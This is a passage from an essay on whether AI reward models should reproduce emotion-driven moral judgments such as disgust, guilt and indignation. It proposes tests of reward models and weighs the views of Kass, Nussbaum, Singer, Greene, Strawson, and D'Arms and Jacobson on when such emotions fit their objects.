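The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how strongly training follows the reward. Suppose a language model is equally likely to call the meal wrong or not wrong before training, and β is 1. The original reward model scores "wrong" 1.8 points below "not wrong", so the trained model would condemn the meal about 14% of the time. If emotion ratings raised the reward model's converted rating to the human rating of 3.9, "wrong" would score 1.8 points above "not wrong", and the trained model would condemn the meal about 86% of the time.

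Real training may depart from this rule, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez did not test how the reward models they studied affect trained models. To test this, researchers would need to train separate copies of one language model with the ordinary reward model, the emotion-trained one and the one trained on shuffled ratings. They should compare the copies' conduct as well as their verdicts. For example, if a copy working as an agent accidentally deleted a user's files, the researchers would record whether it admitted this and tried to restore them.

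### What the results would show

The three further tests bear differently on the three meanings of "modeling moral emotions".

| Result | Explicit emotion variable | Learned emotion representation | Emotional state in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion ratings improve predictions more than the control ratings do | For | Against the claim that it is enough by itself | No evidence either way |
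| Emotion ratings add nothing | Against, for prediction | For, if the model already reproduces the human disgust effect | No evidence either way |
| Removing the disgust direction weakens the disgust effect far more than other verdicts | Against, if the model had reproduced the human effect | For | Weakly for |
| Removal changes nothing, or weakens all verdicts equally | For, if the model also has a gap | Against a special role in moral verdicts | Weakly against |
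| Emotion-trained rewards change conduct more than shuffled ones do | For | For, if removing the direction undoes the change | Weakly for, if the agent also repairs harm in new kinds of task |
| Emotion-trained and shuffled rewards have the same effect | Against | Against the claim that ratings strengthen it | Weakly against, if the agent doesn't repair harm either |

The last column is weak throughout because a model can represent an emotion without having it. The strongest result would be an agent that repairs harm it causes someone by mistake, but stops making repairs when researchers remove its guilt direction, even though it still says that repair is right. A representation that worked this way would have much of the function of guilt, but the test would not show whether the agent felt anything.

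### Other explanations for a gap

Readers may perceive harm in a story whose author intended no victims. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* describes an experiment in which people saw more suffering in a child's face after reading about someone rubbing feces on a Bible. In three studies reported in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, Schein, Ritter and Gray (2016) found that perceived harm accounted for much, and often all, of the link between disgust and condemnation. They acknowledge that this kind of analysis can't prove causation.

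Suppose raters in the example put the harm at 1.2 for burying the family's dog, 5.1 for secretly burying the neighbors' dog and 2.1 for eating the family's dog. Burying the neighbors' dog is rated 3.9 points more harmful than burying the family's dog and 3.9 points more wrong, so each extra point of harm goes with one extra point of wrongness. Eating the family's dog is rated 0.9 points more harmful than burying it, so harm could explain 0.9 of the 2.4-point disgust effect, leaving 1.5. But if disgust made people see the harm, subtracting it would remove part of disgust's effect. Researchers should report both the 2.4 and the 1.5, and ask separately about harm to the family, to other people and to society.

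*Oddness and unpleasantness.* As with Delphi, a model might condemn the meal only because it is unusual. Schein and colleagues found that weirdness also helped predict people's judgments of disgusting acts. A version in which the family buries the dog in a party hat would test for this, because it is odd but not disgusting. Another version, in which the family buries the dog beside a rotting rat, would test whether the model is reacting to something disgusting that is not part of the family's act. Unpleasant surroundings can affect models. Shaw and colleagues found that unpleasant stories generally made models more likely to say that everyone in a later, unrelated conflict was at fault.

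The stories should not say that anyone was disgusted, because a model could react to the word and ignore the facts. Emotion words also carry information. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* suggests that a narrator's relief implies that he expected trouble, and so knew he was doing wrong. To check whether a model is reacting to the word, researchers could add "to the neighbors' disgust" to the burial. If the model reacts to this phrase but not to the meal, it is responding to the word.

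*Deliberate training.* A reward model that developers taught not to condemn harmless acts could differ from human judgments even if it has the information to predict them. To test for this, researchers can ask whether most people would say the family did wrong, instead of whether it did. If the model scores the accurate answer higher on this new question but still scores answers that excuse the meal higher on the original one, it can predict people's reaction but gives it little weight.

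Researchers could also compare versions of the model trained with and without safety data, because safety training can change preferences it wasn't meant to change. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested a reward model whose developers had trained it on data designed to reduce bias. It was among the best at avoiding racial and religious stereotypes, but in 69% of pairs it preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant one that contained a stereotype.

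A test may mislead if its questions are unlike those in real use, where reward models normally score full answers to users rather than one-line verdicts. On one set of moral cases, a reward model preferred the acceptable act only 39% of the time when the prompt asked whether an action was acceptable and the answer simply described the act. The figure was 99.6% when the prompt instead asked for a description of an acceptable action. A gap that appears with only one wording is weak evidence of how the model will behave in use.

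Researchers should therefore repeat the test with realistic answers of equal length, one condemning the meal and one excusing it, and have a third group choose between them as annotators would. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the model's score difference into a predicted share of choices, which researchers can compare directly with the real share. If people call the meal wrong but prefer the answer that doesn't lecture them, a reward model that favors the same answer has learned their preferences correctly. In that case, the distinction is missing from the labels, and a better reward model trained on them would not restore it.

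## Whether a model should reproduce emotion-driven judgments

A test might show that a reward model misses most of the effect of disgust on people's verdicts. Developers would then have to decide whether that is a fault. They have a reason to correct the model if disgust helps people notice real wrongs, but the correction could teach it a prejudice if disgust mostly misleads people.

### Kass on repugnance

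After scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, many people found the idea of cloning a human revolting but couldn't say why. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, the bioethicist Leon Kass (1998) argues that they should trust the feeling. He grants that revulsion is not an argument, and that people now accept some things that once revolted them. But in crucial cases, he writes, revulsion is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it".

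Kass starts from acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as incest between a father and a consenting daughter, mutilating a corpse, or eating human flesh. He doubts that anyone can fully explain why these acts are wrong, but says this doesn't make us distrust our horror at them. He thinks we are more suspicious of someone who objects to incest only because of the genetic risks. He concludes that widespread repugnance is evidence of a wrong, and that anyone who dismisses it as timidity or superstition has the burden of proof.

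Kass also explains why the usual arguments might miss such a wrong. Debates about reproductive technology tend to ask whether everyone consented and whether anyone suffered bodily harm, which he thinks leaves out what it means to have a child. He objects that a cloned child would be the twin of its own parent, that people would compare it with the person it was copied from, and that its makers would have designed it instead of accepting whoever arrived. On this account, repugnance alerted people to a wrong before they could give these reasons.

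People who condemn Julie and Mark, the siblings who slept together, may also be responding to risks they cannot name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the siblings' secret could still cause emotional trouble, for instance at the sister's wedding three years later.

But repugnance feels the same whether or not it is wise. In 1972 Kass warned that producing babies without sex would undermine the support biological parenthood gives to monogamous marriage. In vitro fertilization has since become routine. Kass could reply that people were wrong to get used to it, but we can't tell from the original reaction whether it came from insight or unfamiliarity.

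### The replies of Kelly and Nussbaum

The philosopher Daniel Kelly argues that disgust evolved to protect people from poisons and infections. Such a defense should produce many false alarms, because refusing good food is less harmful than eating bad food. Cultures later attached disgust to social rules and to outsiders. Kelly concludes that our disgust at an act gives us no reason to think the act is wrong.

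Disgust could be evidence that a practice is wrong even if it didn't evolve for that purpose, just as people can prove theorems though our ability to do mathematics presumably didn't evolve for proving them. The origin of disgust matters less than how often it accompanies real wrongs today. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new practices are wrong, and that people feel disgust at 80% of the wrong ones and 40% of the harmless ones. They would then feel disgust at 8 wrong practices and 36 harmless ones, so a practice that disgusts people would have an 18% chance of being wrong, up from 10%. That increase would justify a closer look at the practice, but it would not put the burden of proof on its defenders.

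These numbers are invented, and the real ones would be hard to find. We would first have to determine, without relying on disgust, which practices are wrong. We have no way to do that for wrongs we can't articulate through reason, which are the ones Kass cares about most.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects to disgust because it has fed antisemitism, racism, sexism and the persecution of gay people. In her view, people are uneasy about their own animal bodies and project what disgusts them, such as smells and decay, onto groups they want to rank below themselves. She would base the law on harm to others rather than disgust. If she is right, a model that reproduced verdicts based on disgust would tend to be wrong about the same groups that people have mistreated in the past.

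### Singer's and Greene's arguments against some intuitions

The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer thinks we should distrust some emotional reactions besides disgust. For most of human history, people could kill only at close range, so they evolved a strong aversion to hitting and pushing but none to flipping switches. Singer thinks this explains why most people would divert the trolley but not push the man off the footbridge. He sees no moral difference between killing in a way that was possible a million years ago and killing in a way that became possible only recently, so he concludes that we should approve of both diverting the trolley and pushing the man.

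Greene argues similarly that our aversion to the push responds to morally irrelevant features. According to Heinzelmann's *Deontology Defended* (2018), Greene then treats duty-based moral theories as rationalizations of such emotions. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene argues that we should rely less on automatic reactions when a problem is new, because they become reliable through trial and error in evolution, in a culture or in one person's life. Human cloning is a new problem, so Greene's advice would be to distrust the repugnance that Kass relies on.

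One objection is that the judgments Singer and Greene keep may also rest on feeling. Someone who approves of the push has to care that five people would die. In Greene's brain-imaging research, approval was associated with activity in a region linked to emotion. Greene suggested that some emotions work like alarms and others like a currency that people can weigh. Singer calls it a rational intuition that five deaths are worse than one, and doubts that this intuition is a product of evolution. The philosopher Selim Berker replies that evolution presumably shaped both kinds of judgment, directly or indirectly, and that Greene has little evidence for his two kinds of emotion.

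Berker also points out that brain scans cannot show that physical closeness is morally irrelevant, because that premise is itself a moral intuition. Closeness may not even explain people's verdicts. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagines five people sitting on a giant turntable in the trolley's path. Someone can push the turntable to swing them clear, but it will crush a bystander. Kamm judges this permissible, even though it is killing at close range.

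In the case of the family that ate its dog, evolution may likewise explain why people recoil from the meal, but that doesn't show whether the difference between burying a companion and eating it is morally relevant. Developers can use arguments like Singer's to decide which verdicts to examine, but they still need a moral reason to discard one.

### Indignation and guilt

These objections to disgust apply less well to indignation and guilt. Nussbaum herself defends indignation as a basis for law because it concerns harm or injustice, which people can discuss and check.

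In *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson (1963) argues that such emotions respond to people's attitudes toward one another. If someone treads on your hand out of contempt, it hurts no more than if he did it while trying to help you, but you will resent it far more. Resentment is a reaction to another person's ill will or indifference toward you. Indignation is the same reaction on someone else's behalf, and guilt is the corresponding reaction to one's own wrongdoing. All three reflect a demand that people show one another some goodwill.

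Two kinds of information can remove our resentment toward someone who hurt us. An excuse such as "he was pushed" shows that he did not lack goodwill, and we still treat him as responsible for what he does. If we learn instead that he is a small child or severely deluded, we tend to see him as someone to manage, train or cure. This *objective attitude*, as Strawson calls it, can include fear, pity and even repulsion, but not resentment.

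Repulsion and indignation can lead people to treat a wrongdoer differently. People who are indignant at a thief still regard him as a member of the moral community who has violated its demands and could apologize, while people who are merely repelled by him may just want him gone.

Strawson holds that to make a moral demand is to be prone to indignation when someone ignores it, and he denies that blame is only a tool for improving behavior. He thinks we can criticize particular cases of blame, but that the practice as a whole needs no outside justification and we couldn't give it up. McGeer (2014) reads his defense as partly consequentialist, because it also relies on the good effects of holding people responsible.

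If Strawson is right, a model with no tendency toward indignation can report that people hold someone responsible but can't itself hold that person responsible. It might still predict blame accurately from facts about intentions and excuses. The difference would matter more when the model gives advice. Suppose a user says a friend read her diary aloud at a party. A model that took the objective attitude would tell her how to manage the friend, for example by locking the diary away. A better answer would also say the friend wronged her and owes her an apology. A model could say this without feeling anything, if it had learned when indignation is justified.

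Indignation can also go wrong, and Strawson admits that such attitudes invite self-deception and unconscious sadism. But learning what someone intended can correct it. We should stop feeling indignant about an injury once we learn it was an accident, whereas we may find the meal just as disgusting after learning that the family meant no disrespect.

### When an emotion fits its object

According to the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, an emotion is correct, or *fits* its object, if the object has the feature that the emotion presents it as having. Fear, for example, fits a real danger. Whether an emotion fits is a separate question from whether it is useful or whether others approve of it. Yao (2023), in *The good fit*, discusses two of their examples. A widow's grief may harm her children, but her husband's death is still a sorrow. It may be wrong to be amused by a racist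 joke, but the joke could still be funny. D'Arms and Jacobson call it the *moralistic fallacy* to infer that an emotion doesn't fit because it is wrong to feel it.

Guilt can also differ from the moral verdict on an act. Olson (2023), reviewing D'Arms and Jacobson's book *Rational Sentimentalism*, describes a truck driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. D'Arms and Jacobson say that guilt does not fit, but that the driver is admirable for feeling it. They also discuss the mythical king Agamemnon, who sacrifices his daughter so that his fleet will succeed. Even if this was the right thing to do, they think guilt fits because he betrayed her. Olson replies that the betrayal may itself have been a wrong that other considerations outweighed.

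Yao (2024) explains that, for D'Arms and Jacobson, to call something disgusting is to claim that a suitably placed person has sufficient reason to feel disgust at it. Someone can accept that claim about the meal of dog meat and still think the family did nothing wrong. On this account, a model that condemned the meal merely because it is disgusting would confuse being disgusting with being wrong. It would commit the moralistic fallacy if it instead denied that the meal was disgusting because disgust has caused so much harm.

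The distinction also matters for training on preferences, because users' ratings measure which emotions they welcome, not which ones fit.

It is less clear how to tell whether an emotion fits. D'Arms and Jacobson defend anger by arguing that it reflects a concern that supports much else in human psychology and would be very damaging to remove. Olson objects that hostility to outsiders might pass the same test. D'Arms and Jacobson answer that critical reflection undermines some human tendencies, but Olson asks why it couldn't undermine anger too. Yao argues that judging fit is not morally neutral, because feeling the right emotions requires caring about the right things.

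D'Arms and Jacobson also claim that we can't say when emotions such as fear or amusement fit their objects without referring to human responses. In *What Is Rational Sentimentalism?*, Berker (2025) disputes this. If D'Arms and Jacobson are right, a model would have to represent human responses to learn when these emotions fit, but if Berker is right, it might learn this from the objects alone.

### Three targets for a model

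Developers can aim for a model to match one of three things, and only some of them make a missing disgust effect a fault:

| Target | What the model should match | When a missing disgust effect is a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts as given | What people say when first asked | Whenever disgust changes those answers |
| Verdicts after reflection | What people still say after learning the facts and considering objections | Only if the effect survives reflection |
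| Understanding without agreement | Why people react as they do, whatever the model's own verdict | If the model can't explain or anticipate the reaction |

The second target resembles *reflective equilibrium*, a method the philosopher John Rawls proposed. People adjust their moral principles to fit their considered judgments, and the judgments to fit the principles, until the two agree. Singer objects that this gives too much weight to judgments that evolution or a religious upbringing may have produced. He doesn't object to a version that lets people reject any of these judgments after reflection, but he thinks that version gives little guidance. Developers would face the same choice when deciding which arguments people should hear before giving their final verdicts.

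Suppose Ruth and Clara live next door to the family that ate its dog. At first, both call the meal wrong. After a week of thinking, both decide that it harmed nobody and that the family did nothing wrong. Yet neither will go there for dinner. Ruth keeps thinking about the pan the family cooked the dog in, and Clara used to walk the dog, so the house makes her sad.

A model could match the women's first verdicts or their later ones without representing emotions. Developers could ask many people the same question twice, a week apart, and train the model on either set of answers. But Ruth and Clara gave the same verdict both times, so no one could tell them apart by their verdicts alone.

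Suppose the family asks the model how to get Ruth and Clara to come back. Apologizing for a wrong would not address why they stay away, because neither woman thinks the family did wrong. A meal at a restaurant might work for Ruth, while Clara might want to talk about the dog. To give this advice, the model has to infer disgust from Ruth's remark about the pan and grief from Clara's memories, and know what each emotion leads people to do. It also has to know that an emotion can outlast the belief that went with it, as when people fear flying although they know it is safe. The third target therefore requires the model to represent emotions, but a learned representation would be enough, and the model would not have to feel them.

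### What is lost when models discount purity

Some models already judge impurity more leniently than people do. Discounting purity by default is not neutral, though developers might welcome it because of the harm that disgust has done. It favors the view of the elite-university students in the 1993 study of the dog story over that of most other respondents, who moralized such acts.

A model that considers only harm would give some people bad advice. Suppose a woman who keeps kosher asks what to do about a pan in which a guest has fried pork. The model would tell her to wash it well, which addresses hygiene but not the religious obligation she was asking about. Questions about how to prepare a body for burial or behave at a shrine raise the same problem. Many such rules express respect for the dead or for something sacred, and people can follow them without feeling any disgust.

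Communities could also lose some of the trust and cooperation that, Haidt argues, shared sacred practices support even when they have no other obvious benefit. He would weigh that benefit against the harm to the people a taboo restricts. A taboo on sex with animals prevents very few people from living a full life, while one on homosexuality prevents a great many. If one widely used model discounts every purity rule, it may weaken both kinds of taboo without anyone having compared them. It would also discard the early warnings that Kass values, some of which may point to harms that people have not yet identified.

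Members of a community also disagree with each other, and purity rules often place the greatest burden on members who have little say in them. Developers could therefore have a model treat purity differently depending on whom its verdict would restrict. When people ask how to follow their own rules, the model can reason within those rules. If a parent asks whether to disown a gay son, the model should take the parent's disgust into account when replying, but not count it as evidence that the son has done wrong.
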